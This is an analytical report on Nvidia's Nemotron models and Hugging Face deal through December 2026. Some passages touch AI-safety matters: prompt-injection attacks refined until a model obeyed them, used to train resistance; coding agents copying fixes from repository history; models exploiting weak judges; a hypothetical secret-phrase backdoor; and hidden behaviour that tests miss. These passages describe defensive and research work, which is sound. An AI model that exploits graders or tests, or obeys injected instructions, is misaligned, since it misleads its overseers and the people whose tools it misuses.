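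The lock-in would come from the software and formats used with the model, rather than from its parameters, which are ordinary files that a rival chip maker can write software to run. An insurer, for example, might fine-tune Super with Nvidia's NeMo toolkit, compress it to NVFP4 and serve it with TensorRT-LLM. To move to AMD's chips, it would have to replace the serving software, convert the model to another format, and check that its answers hadn't changed. It might well decide that a 20% saving on hardware wasn't worth the trouble. More than 7.5 million developers already use CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's chips, and related software tools. Nvidia also sells a paid software suite for companies that run AI models.

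The best reply to the critics is that the alternatives often bind customers more tightly. A company that builds on a closed model can't choose the chips, and loses the model if the provider retires it. The insurer could keep its copy of Super and move it to other chips at some expense. It could avoid much of that expense by starting with the 16-bit version and with serving software that supports several makes of chip. It's fair to say that Nvidia hopes for lock-in, but this kind is weak, and strongest for customers who want maximum speed.

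Nathan Lambert's case for American open models raises a different worry, which is dependence on one company's plans. Meta's retreat shows how quickly a sponsor can lose interest. Nvidia is a safer sponsor in one respect, because it sells the hardware, while Meta had no direct way to earn money from other people's use of the models it gave away. Nvidia should keep supporting open models as long as they help sell its chips, and the warning in its annual report describes when they would stop helping.

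### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Huang announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where most developers of open models publish them. More than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Nvidia says it is the site's largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets.

Nvidia is paying $12,930,300,000 for Hugging Face. The figure was evidently chosen to match the hugging-face emoji, which is number 129303 in Unicode, the standard list of characters. About $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's shareholders, and up to $1 billion is for shares to retain employees. The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion* puts Hugging Face's revenue at about $150 million a year, so Nvidia is paying around 86 times annual revenue. The price equals about 22 days of Nvidia's own sales at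 its fiscal 2026 rate.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Huang over the summer because he thought his company needed more computing power and support to keep growing. They reached an agreement within weeks. Hugging Face was previously valued at $4.5 billion in 2023, when it took investment from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce. No single chip maker controlled it then, which was a modest guarantee of neutrality that the sale would end.

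Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every developer's models, and that users will be free to choose their own cloud and chips. He also wrote that users won't need Nvidia's hardware to build on the site or deploy models through it. According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks these promises, Nvidia repeated most of them in its SEC filing, including continued support for "other silicon vendors", but the filing doesn't include the promise that Nvidia hardware won't be required.

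Nvidia has a good reason to keep its word about models. It gains when people run Qwen or Kimi on its chips, and driving away the developers of those models would make Hugging Face worth less. Its interests are different for chips. Nvidia could keep every promise and still make its own hardware the menu default, which many users would never change, or get new models working on its own chips a month before AMD's. Fortune says Hugging Face, which rents out computing for running models, could also help Nvidia use spare capacity from the cloud deals it has guaranteed. That would give Nvidia another reason to steer users towards its own machines.

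A smaller problem is that, after the sale, Nvidia would own the download counts that researchers use to compare open models, including its own. Nvidia could reassure people by letting outsiders audit the counts.

The US Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's Hugging Face deal. Officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, but not the specific questions (*Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*, EconoTimes, 2026).

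These questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍's article says that officials are also examining whether Nvidia offered customers a larger allocation of chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. (Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a chip startup, in a $20 billion deal in December 2025.) If Nvidia did that, Hugging Face would give it one more product to tie to its chips. An investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing and need not end in a lawsuit, as the article notes. Stan also mentions a French competition investigation of Nvidia, separately from the Hugging Face deal.

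The deal briefly looked less certain in November, when Huang left as chief executive. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy without Huang, who had championed open models. Delangue reaffirmed his own commitment to them in response. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and he returned to work on 1 December. Three days later, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it.

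## June to December 2026: Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nemotron 3.5 and the plan for Nemotron 4

Nvidia released its largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in June 2026, three months before it announced the Hugging Face deal. Several smaller models followed under the name Nemotron 3.5, and Nvidia expects the first Nemotron 4 model in early 2027.

### From Super to Ultra

Ultra has the same basic design as Super, including the compressed experts and multi-token prediction. Nvidia mainly made the layers wider.

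| | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 120.6 billion | 550 billion |
| Active parameters | 12.7 billion | 55 billion |
| Layers | 88 | 108 |
| Numbers representing each token | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Experts per layer, and used per token | 512 and 22 | 512 and 22 |
| Parameters per small expert | 5.5 million | 21 million |
| Pretraining tokens | 25 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Pretraining operations (estimate) | 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

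*Nemotron 3 Ultra* mentions 48 expert layers. It also gives about 64,000 tokens as the length of text at which the attention cache outgrows the Mamba-2 state. That figure is correct only if the other 60 layers are 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers. The attention cache therefore grows by 6,144 bytes per token at 8 bits per number, only 50% more than Super's, although Ultra is more than four times the size.

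The parameters need far more memory, about 1.1 terabytes at 16 bits each and roughly 350 gigabytes in the compressed version, which averages 5.03 bits per parameter.

Nvidia kept most of Super's pretraining mixture and added 173 billion tokens of newer code from GitHub, along with synthetic questions and legal texts. These legal texts made up only 0.1% of the last 5 trillion tokens. In a trial on a partly trained Nano, the legal data raised the average score on LegalBench, a set of legal tests, from 64.6 to 74.7.

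Nvidia generated some of the new questions from the training portions of many public test datasets, using the same formats and leaving out the portions used for scoring. Adding these questions to a trial run raised the GPQA science score from 30.8 to 41.9 but raised the MMLU-Pro score by less than 2 points. Practice with the question format may explain part of the GPQA gain, so test scores for Ultra's base model may slightly overstate its ability.

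### Two failures during pretraining

The loss started to rise twice during pretraining, when it should have kept falling. Nvidia found the cause of the first rise, which came at about 8 trillion tokens. To speed up communication between chips, it had started adding up some gradients in 16 bits instead of 32. The multi-token prediction layers contribute only small gradients to the output layer, and a 16-bit sum can lose small contributions. Just above 1, for example, the format's values are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored the 32-bit sums, and the run recovered.

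The loss rose again at about 16 trillion tokens, and this time Nvidia never found out why. It did see warning signs. By 12 trillion tokens, the busiest expert in the first expert layer was receiving about 12 times the average number of tokens, and some of the values passed between early layers had begun to spike.

Switching everything to 16 bits didn't help, although the 4-bit format was an obvious possible cause. Going back to the 15-trillion-token point in training and starting to lower the learning rate early did help. Nvidia then shortened the whole run to 20 trillion tokens, so Ultra got less training than planned.

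Ultra also provides better evidence than Super about how much 4-bit training degrades a model. Nvidia branched off the training run at three points, continued each branch in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, and found that the 4-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. The gap was smaller than in its earlier, smaller models. But each branch inherited parameters already trained in 4 bits, so the test could miss damage that had built up over trillions of tokens.

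### Learning from more than ten teachers

Super's reinforcement learning mixed many kinds of task. Adding more kinds gives each one a smaller share of every batch and makes it hard to improve them all together. For Ultra, Nvidia ran a mixed stage and then a new one called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. It trained more than ten specialised versions of the model, for work such as coding, web search and office tasks, and used them to teach a single student model.

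In ordinary distillation, the student often learns from existing text. Here it learns from its own attempts.

1. **Attempt.** The student answers a prompt, for example a request to fix a bug.
2. **Compare.** The software-engineering teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. **Adjust.** Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher's was lower.

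The signal for each token is ln(*p*<sub>teacher</sub>) − ln(*p*<sub>student</sub>). If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is ln 2, or about +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is about −1.10. This method scores every token, whereas a pass/fail test of the finished program produces one score for thousands of tokens.

Nvidia did two rounds, making improved teachers from the student in between.

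| Test | Before distillation | After two rounds | Specialised teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The method worked well for agent tasks and poorly for expert questions. Nvidia says this is because a teacher can only judge what the student writes. If the student never tries the line of reasoning that solves a problem, the teacher has nothing useful to reward. For agent tasks, Nvidia reduced this difficulty by first fine-tuning the student briefly on examples like the teachers' own. Without that step, the GDPval score reached only 35.3. The same step hardly changed the HLE score.

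Chinese models were again important sources of training examples. DeepSeek's V4 Pro generated the solutions for the reasoning teacher, and MiniMax and GLM models generated some of the hardest web-search examples. However, Nvidia built its new judge for chat answers from Ultra instead of Qwen3, because larger models had become better at exploiting the weaknesses of smaller judges.

Exploitation was also a problem in coding. An agent fixing an old bug could copy the real fix from the project's later history, so Nvidia deleted that history from the training repositories and blocked downloads from GitHub.

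Nvidia trained another teacher to resist indirect prompt injection. In its training tasks, a document such as a CV or support ticket contained a hidden instruction to misuse a tool. Nvidia used Super to rewrite these instructions repeatedly until Nano followed them, then trained the teacher on the successful attacks. This is more targeted than Super's safety training, but Nvidia's main comparison of Ultra with rival models doesn't test how well they resist such attacks.

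### Ultra's scores and speed

Nvidia tested Ultra and six open models, all from Chinese developers, under the same conditions. The table shows four of the six.

| Test | Ultra | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Qwen3.5-397B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 46.7 | 50.4 | 54.7 | 34.6 | 54.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 56.4 | 67.2 | 59.3 | 49.9 | 49.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.9 | 69.5 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 74.0 |
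| TauBench V3 (customer service) | 70.9 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| BrowseComp | 44.4 | 61.3 | 59.4 | 40.5 | 59.4 |
| PinchBench (personal assistant) | 90.0 | 90.2 | 81.2 | 86.6 | 88.6 |
| ProfBench (professional research) | 56.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 59.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 87.0 | 91.0 | 86.1 | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| HLE, without tools | 26.7 | 34.8 | 27.2 | 28.5 | 37.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over documents) | 65.4 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
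| RULER, 1 million tokens | 94.7 | – | – | 90.1 | 94.2 |

Nvidia calls Ultra's accuracy "on-par" with leading open models. That is fair when Ultra is compared with Qwen3.5-397B but generous when it is compared with Kimi, which was well ahead in command-line work and web research. Ultra came first in only 2 of the 35 results in Nvidia's full list: RULER and a test of whether models avoid making up answers.

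Ultra came within 4 points of the top score on both PinchBench and ProfBench. These results deserve extra weight because Nvidia couldn't have tuned Ultra to the tests. It set both aside during development and ran them once, on the finished model.

Ultra led in avoiding invented answers but was weak in knowledge. It correctly answered 24.1% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, about half of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 46.8%. But it declined to answer 78.7% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 5.7% for DeepSeek. Out of 100 questions, Ultra would therefore give about 16 wrong answers and DeepSeek about 50. For an agent that acts on its own answers, giving fewer wrong ones could matter more than the difference in knowledge. Ultra declined only 4.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and later training deliberately raised that rate.

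Nvidia's speed tests used the same input and output lengths as its best-known test of Super. Ultra had 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5-397B. This time all the models ran in 4-bit NVFP4. But Ultra ran on Nvidia's own serving program and the others ran on vLLM, so software may account for part of the lead. Ultra's design must also account for some of it, because Ultra uses more active parameters per token than the other three and would otherwise be slower.

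The scores in the table come from the 16-bit version. The 4-bit version, which produced the speed results, scored 2.5 points lower on Terminal Bench and 2.2 lower on SWE-Bench Verified. Most users would probably accept the lower scores for the extra speed.

Artificial Analysis measured an average of about 183 tokens per second across hosting companies, around three times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*. The median price was $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens. Users can choose a medium-effort mode, which in Nvidia's tests used about 2.5 times fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by about 7%.

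On the firm's Intelligence Index, the 4-bit version of Ultra scored 47.7 and the 16-bit version scored 48.2. Ultra was the highest-ranked American open-weight model at release, ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B at 39.2, but several Chinese models ranked higher. Super had scored 36 three months earlier. The improvement took about three and a half times as much pretraining computation, plus the more elaborate post-training.

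### The Nemotron 3.5 models

With Nemotron 3.5, Nvidia turned to smaller models.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Parameters | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | August | 30 billion, 3 billion active | Fast text generation |
| Super VL | October | 120 billion | Agents that work with text and images |
| Bolt 74B-A9B | October | 74 billion, 9 billion active | Agents on a workstation or PC |
| Bolt E4B | Planned for late October | – | Robots, cars and household devices |
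| Decision | Planned for mid-December | 8 billion | Quick choices within a larger system |

Lightning is the same size as Nano. Nvidia offers it in NVFP4 under the OpenMDW licence. At 4.5 bits per parameter, it would take up about 17 gigabytes, so it could fit on a good gaming graphics card with some memory left for the text being processed.

Super VL's main addition to Super is the ability to read images. An agent using it could, for example, check a photographed receipt against an expense claim. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* that Nvidia used about 26 trillion tokens in pretraining and continued pretraining. Super VL starts from Super's parameters, so that total probably includes the 25 trillion tokens Nvidia had already used for Super, which would leave only about a trillion new ones.

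The change in post-training was larger. Nvidia used 3.8 million examples, about half as many as for Super, but 100 reinforcement-learning environments instead of 21. Nvidia says the resulting model is comparable to its largest reasoning models at a fifth of the size, and generates text nearly five times as fast as other models in its class. Dotson gives no test scores and names no rivals to support either claim. This makes the speed figure especially hard to interpret, because Super's lead varied so much depending on the rival and the test.

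Bolt's new technique is 2-bit compression. Nvidia based the 74-billion-parameter version on Super VL and made it fit into 24 gigabytes of memory. At 2 bits each, the parameters take up 18.5 gigabytes, which leaves 5.5 for everything else. In NVFP4 they would take up about 42. The compression could reduce accuracy because 2 bits can distinguish only four values, while NVFP4 has sixteen bit patterns. Super lost little accuracy at 4 bits, but that is almost no evidence of how well a model works at 2 bits, so developers should compare Bolt with a smaller model at higher precision before relying on it.

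Decision, the smallest of the models with a published size, is meant to choose a system's next step. It will classify documents, pick models and tools, and pass difficult requests to a larger model or a person, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Plans to Release Eight-Billion-Parameter Decision Model in Mid-December* (2026). In a customer-service system, it might send a password reset to a simple program, a billing question to Super VL and a legal threat to a person.

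This could save a lot of computing if most requests are easy. If Decision is a dense model, it needs about 16 billion operations per token, compared with 25 billion for Super and 110 billion for Ultra. Replacing Super would therefore save only about a third of the computing per token, so most of the benefit would have to come from giving short answers without long reasoning. But sending a hard request to a weak model can mean doing the work twice.

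### The Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia credits some of this work to the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies it brought together in March 2026. In July, Nvidia formed a separate coalition on AI safety and cybersecurity tools.

| Members | Main business |
|---|---|
| Mistral | Language models |
| Black Forest Labs | Image models |
| H Company | AI agents |
| Perplexity | AI search |
| Databricks | Data and AI software |
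| CrowdStrike, ReversingLabs, Veracode | Cybersecurity |

Briski (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* that Coalition members supply "data, research and expertise". A security company, for instance, can supply examples of real attacks, which are hard to find on the public web. Nvidia doesn't break down contributions by member, so it is hard to judge how much the Coalition has improved the models.

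Nvidia trained Super VL and publishes the Nemotron models as its own. Ownership matters less than it would for a closed model, because members and their competitors can all download the weights, but Nvidia still chooses what to release and when. The Coalition therefore does little to meet Lambert's wish for several American laboratories that can each train strong open models, especially as some members, including Mistral, are European. Mistral still develops its own models independently. Nvidia compared Ultra's base model with one of them, Mistral Large 3, and Ultra's base model scored higher on MMLU-Pro, 79.1 to 67.4.

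### The plan for Nemotron 4

The first details of Nemotron 4 came from unnamed employees. On 11 August, The Information reported that the largest model would have at least a trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as Ultra, and that Nvidia wanted it to challenge the best open models. The employees said it could be ready by late autumn, although final training wasn't complete. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) added that Nvidia had confirmed it was working on Nemotron 4 but hadn't confirmed these details.

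Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, five days before the quarterly results. Nvidia's board said it expected the product roadmap "to continue without interruption". Nvidia set out its plans for Nemotron 4 on 1 December, the day Huang returned to work.

Nvidia announced that the first model, Nemotron 4 Super, will come out in early 2027. According to 杨 (2026), in *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型*, larger Ultra and cheaper Lightning versions will follow, and the family will handle images as well as text. The trillion-parameter model is presumably Ultra. If so, it will come later than the employees had hoped, because Super will come out first.

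Nvidia says Nemotron 4 Super will generate tokens five times as fast, with "frontier accuracy" on agent tasks. Nobody outside the company can test this yet because the model is unreleased. 杨 gives the figure as "up to" five times, in coding, maths and multilingual tests, but doesn't say what Nvidia compared the model with. A fivefold gain would be a major advance if the comparison is with Super VL, but much like what Nvidia already claims for Super VL if it is with a slower rival.

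Nvidia attributes the expected speed to a new architecture but has given few details. It also announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tests for cybersecurity, bias and data protection, with contributions from Microsoft and others. If Nvidia published Nemotron 4's results on these tests, developers would have the kind of safety scores that were missing from Super's technical report.

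## December 2026: Nvidia as an alternative to Chinese open-weight models

Nemotron 4 isn't due until 2027, so in December 2026 Nvidia could offer Nemotron 3 Ultra and the smaller 3.5 models as alternatives. Ultra was the strongest American open-weight model when it came out in June. Six months later it was far behind the leading Chinese models and Amazon's new model, Ergo.

### The gap between open and closed models

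Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. For each open-weight model, the lag is the time between the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score and the date the open model's weights became public.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi still led the open models on 3 December, but its lag had grown to 93 days. Ergo came out on 1 December and scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached about six months before. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

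These scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate based on item response theory. Exam boards use this method to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form, the chance that a model solves a problem is

1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance if its ability is 2 higher. A program then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. Raschka chose this index because the tests in the better-known Intelligence Index change between versions, which makes its scores hard to compare over time.

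The lag depends partly on which date one counts from. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October, so for 12 of the 64 days it was on sale but not yet downloadable. But Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Other measures give a similar gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a person. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can complete tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. When the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks,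 the best open one can manage about 7-hour tasks.

Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. At those rates they would catch up in about 11 months. Raschka's figures give less reason to expect this, because the lag at release has gone up and down: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Where Nvidia's models stand

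Since Ergo led the American open-weight models, any Nvidia model on the Progress Index must have scored below 323. That puts Nvidia at least 177 days behind the closed frontier.

A table that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo suggests the lag is longer. It compares eight open-weight models on 12 tests, and Ultra came last on every test. Here are some of the scores, with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 for reference.

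| Test | Ultra | Mistral Large 4 | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 3.7 | 59.1 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 0.0 | 30.1 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 13.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks) | 0.2 | 3.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 6.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 3.0 | 57.8 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 47.3 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 78.7 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 83.3 |
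| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding test) | 4.1 | 39.4 | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 |

GPT-5.5 beat Ultra on all 12 tests, even though it is the older model. It was already the leading closed model on 30 April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). On this evidence, Ultra was more than seven months behind the leading closed models in December.

Amazon is a competitor and ran most of these tests itself, which may have biased the results. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. However, the AutomationBench scores come from an independent leaderboard, and Ultra did just as badly there. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* also lists a score of 0.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so Ultra's weakness on long agent tasks is probably real.

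On the same page, Ultra scores 12 on the current Intelligence Index, half the median of 24 for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 47.7 in June, but the score fell because the tests changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now divides the weight equally between knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and the tests include very hard agent tasks. Ultra still scores 53.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but almost nothing on the newer version of that test.

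A company with easier work may not notice the difference. Ultra was within about 10 points of Kimi on GDPval-AA, and in June Vals AI's *NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra evaluated across our benchmark suite* (2026) ranked it third among open-weight models on tax questions. Ultra costs $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.30 per million output tokens, about a quarter of Moonshot's launch prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It took 4.7 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 14.2 for large open-weight models. Some of that speed could come from stopping early on tasks it can't do.

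Nvidia's best model may no longer be Ultra. Nvidia (2026) presented Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in October, and Amazon left it out of the comparison. But Nvidia claimed that Super VL is comparable to its largest reasoning models. Even if that is right, it would not bring Nvidia close to Ergo.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, twice as many as Ultra, but Raschka's model catalogue lists 55 billion active parameters for both. The two models therefore need similar amounts of computation per token, and much of Ergo's advantage probably comes from its training.

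Ergo also adds to a risk described in Nvidia's annual report, that popular open models might suit other companies' hardware. Amazon optimised it for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Users can serve it with the common programs vLLM and SGLang, though it was unclear at release how easy that would be. Ergo helps American companies that want to avoid Chinese models, but it also means that the strongest American open-weight model favours the chips of one of Nvidia's rivals.

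### Who uses Nemotron

Lambert and Brand's download counts end in March 2026, about two weeks after Super's release. Qwen had gained about 20 times as many downloads as Nvidia since August 2025, but Super's strong start may have lowered that ratio after the counts ended.

Evidence from hosting companies doesn't suggest a surge in the use of Nemotron. Four companies offered Ultra in December. The host Doubleword retired Super on 30 October, less than eight months after its release. But hosts drop old models quickly, and these numbers leave out companies that run Nemotron on their own machines.

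Nvidia has named many companies in connection with Nemotron but rarely shows that they depend on the models. In October Briski wrote that Salesforce, SAP, Shopify, Dassault Systèmes and others were "working with" Nemotron models and datasets to build agents, which could describe anything from a trial to a product with millions of users. In the same announcement, she wrote that Snowflake's customers were "already using" Kumo, Nvidia's models for making predictions from business data, so the vaguer wording about Nemotron may be deliberate. WPP, an advertising group on her list, has published a benchmark of Super VL on Google's cloud, which shows serious interest but doesn't establish that WPP uses the model regularly.

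Perplexity, a member of the Nemotron Coalition, is a clearer case because it offered Ultra to its Pro subscribers, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*. But subscribers could choose other models instead, so this too is weak evidence of how much Ultra is used.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises support cases. Nvidia has not published a comparable figure for a Nemotron customer.

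DoorDash uses Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia also names it as a user of Kumo. Kumo works on tables of data and can't hold a conversation with a customer, so DoorDash's use of it isn't a sign that the company is replacing the Chinese models.

### The House report of November 2026

The details about Airbnb come from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November. Over seven months, the committees had collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

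Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three broke the law. Airbnb ran the models on U.S. servers, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

The chairmen compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models could be harder to remove because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. It makes several other allegations:

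- **Dependence.** Chinese developers sell below cost with state support. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.
- **Hidden behaviour.** Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.
- **Hacking.** An American developer reported in September that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.
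- **Copying.** Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect the output of American models and train on it.

The committees recommend building an American alternative, tracking which models are in use, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit copying, and agreeing rules with allies. Smalley reports that they also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

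Several of these arguments have weak points. A downloaded model keeps working whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides, unlike network equipment, which needs updates and spare parts from its maker. The new licences apply to new models, so a company like Airbnb would lose access to improvements but not to the model it already runs. It would still have to fine-tune and test a replacement at some point. This can take months, according to the committees, but it is much less work than replacing thousands of radio masts.

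The risk of hacking justifies worry about powerful open-weight models, but it is a weak argument for stopping Airbnb from using Qwen. The committees cite attackers who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not have stopped them from downloading it. An American open-weight model of equal ability would pose the same danger, and the committees' first recommendation is to build one.

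The risk of hidden behaviour is the strongest argument against Chinese open-weight models, especially for agents with access to customers' data or a company's code. But it is a better reason to test every model, including Nemotron, than to choose by country of origin.

The committees also concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model "at the price and performance the market demands". Ultra is cheap enough, since it costs much less than Kimi, and it might perform well enough for summarising support cases. It doesn't perform well enough for Cursor, whose customers want the best coding model they can get. Ergo, released 11 days after the committees published this finding, comes much closer, at least on Amazon's figures.

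Congress had been moving in this direction before November. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. By then, according to Mozilla, Washington had also considered a ban and decided against it. Promoting American open models would help Amazon at least as much as it would help Nvidia.

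### Local control outside the United States

American models are also foreign to companies outside the United States. Nvidia offers European companies local control through models they can train on their own data and run on their own machines.

Jupiter-N is the Welsh and British version of Super. The Polish Bielik project used Nvidia's pruning method but not its model. Switzerland took a more independent route. According to Mozilla, a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

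A ministry that adopts Nemotron instead of Qwen depends on Nvidia rather than Alibaba for future versions, and it has no more say in Nvidia's plans than in Alibaba's. A system that already works doesn't depend much on either company.

A European company that runs Qwen on Nvidia's hardware gets its model and its chips from different suppliers. If it switches to Nemotron, Nvidia supplies both. The company avoids the risks of a Chinese model but becomes more dependent on Nvidia and gives up some bargaining power, particularly if it also adopts Nvidia's number format and serving software.

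Nvidia's published data and recipes reduce this problem more than the weights alone would. If Nvidia stopped releasing models, a national laboratory could use the data and recipes to train a successor. At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, pretraining a model like Ultra would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or roughly $11 million at $2 an hour. Many governments could afford that, even if experiments and staff multiplied the cost several times. The main obstacle would be Nvidia's restrictive contract for most of the pretraining data. A government that is serious about independence should first get its own rights to that data.

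European buyers can also choose a European model, Mistral Large 4, which scored far higher than Ultra on nearly every test in Amazon's table. Although Mistral belongs to Nvidia's Coalition, a French ministry that wants a capable model from a European company has little reason to choose Nemotron instead. Nemotron's main advantage for European buyers is its published data, which matters more to a laboratory than to a ministry.

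### Chinese models in Nvidia's training

Nvidia's independence from China is also incomplete, because Chinese models helped to train both Super and Ultra. This matters for security, but less than using a Chinese model directly. If a developer had hidden a backdoor that made a model write unsafe code whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase, Nvidia's prompts would be very unlikely to contain that phrase, so the model's examples would look normal and Nemotron would not learn the backdoor. But Nemotron could learn a habit that appeared in thousands of examples, such as handling passwords carelessly or avoiding certain political subjects. Nvidia's filter for nationalistic phrases would not catch the careless password handling.

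Buyers can check some of this because Nvidia published much of the fine-tuning data and named the models that generated it. A cautious company could remove the examples generated by Chinese models and fine-tune the base model again, though the result would be somewhat worse than Super at using tools.

If Chinese developers trained on the output of closed American models, as the committees allege, some of what Nemotron learned from DeepSeek or GLM may have originally come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia was much more open about its own use of Chinese models, and DeepSeek had expressly allowed such use of R1. Still, presenting Nemotron as the American alternative to Chinese models is awkward when it owes part of its ability to them.

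If Beijing did restrict access to China's best models, Nvidia would lose some of its best free teacher models. In March it would have had few good open replacements apart from gpt-oss. By December it could probably use Ergo for many agent tasks, if Amazon's licence allows it. Ergo scored only 3 points below Kimi on AutomationBench, but 17 points below it on Terminal-Bench 4.0.
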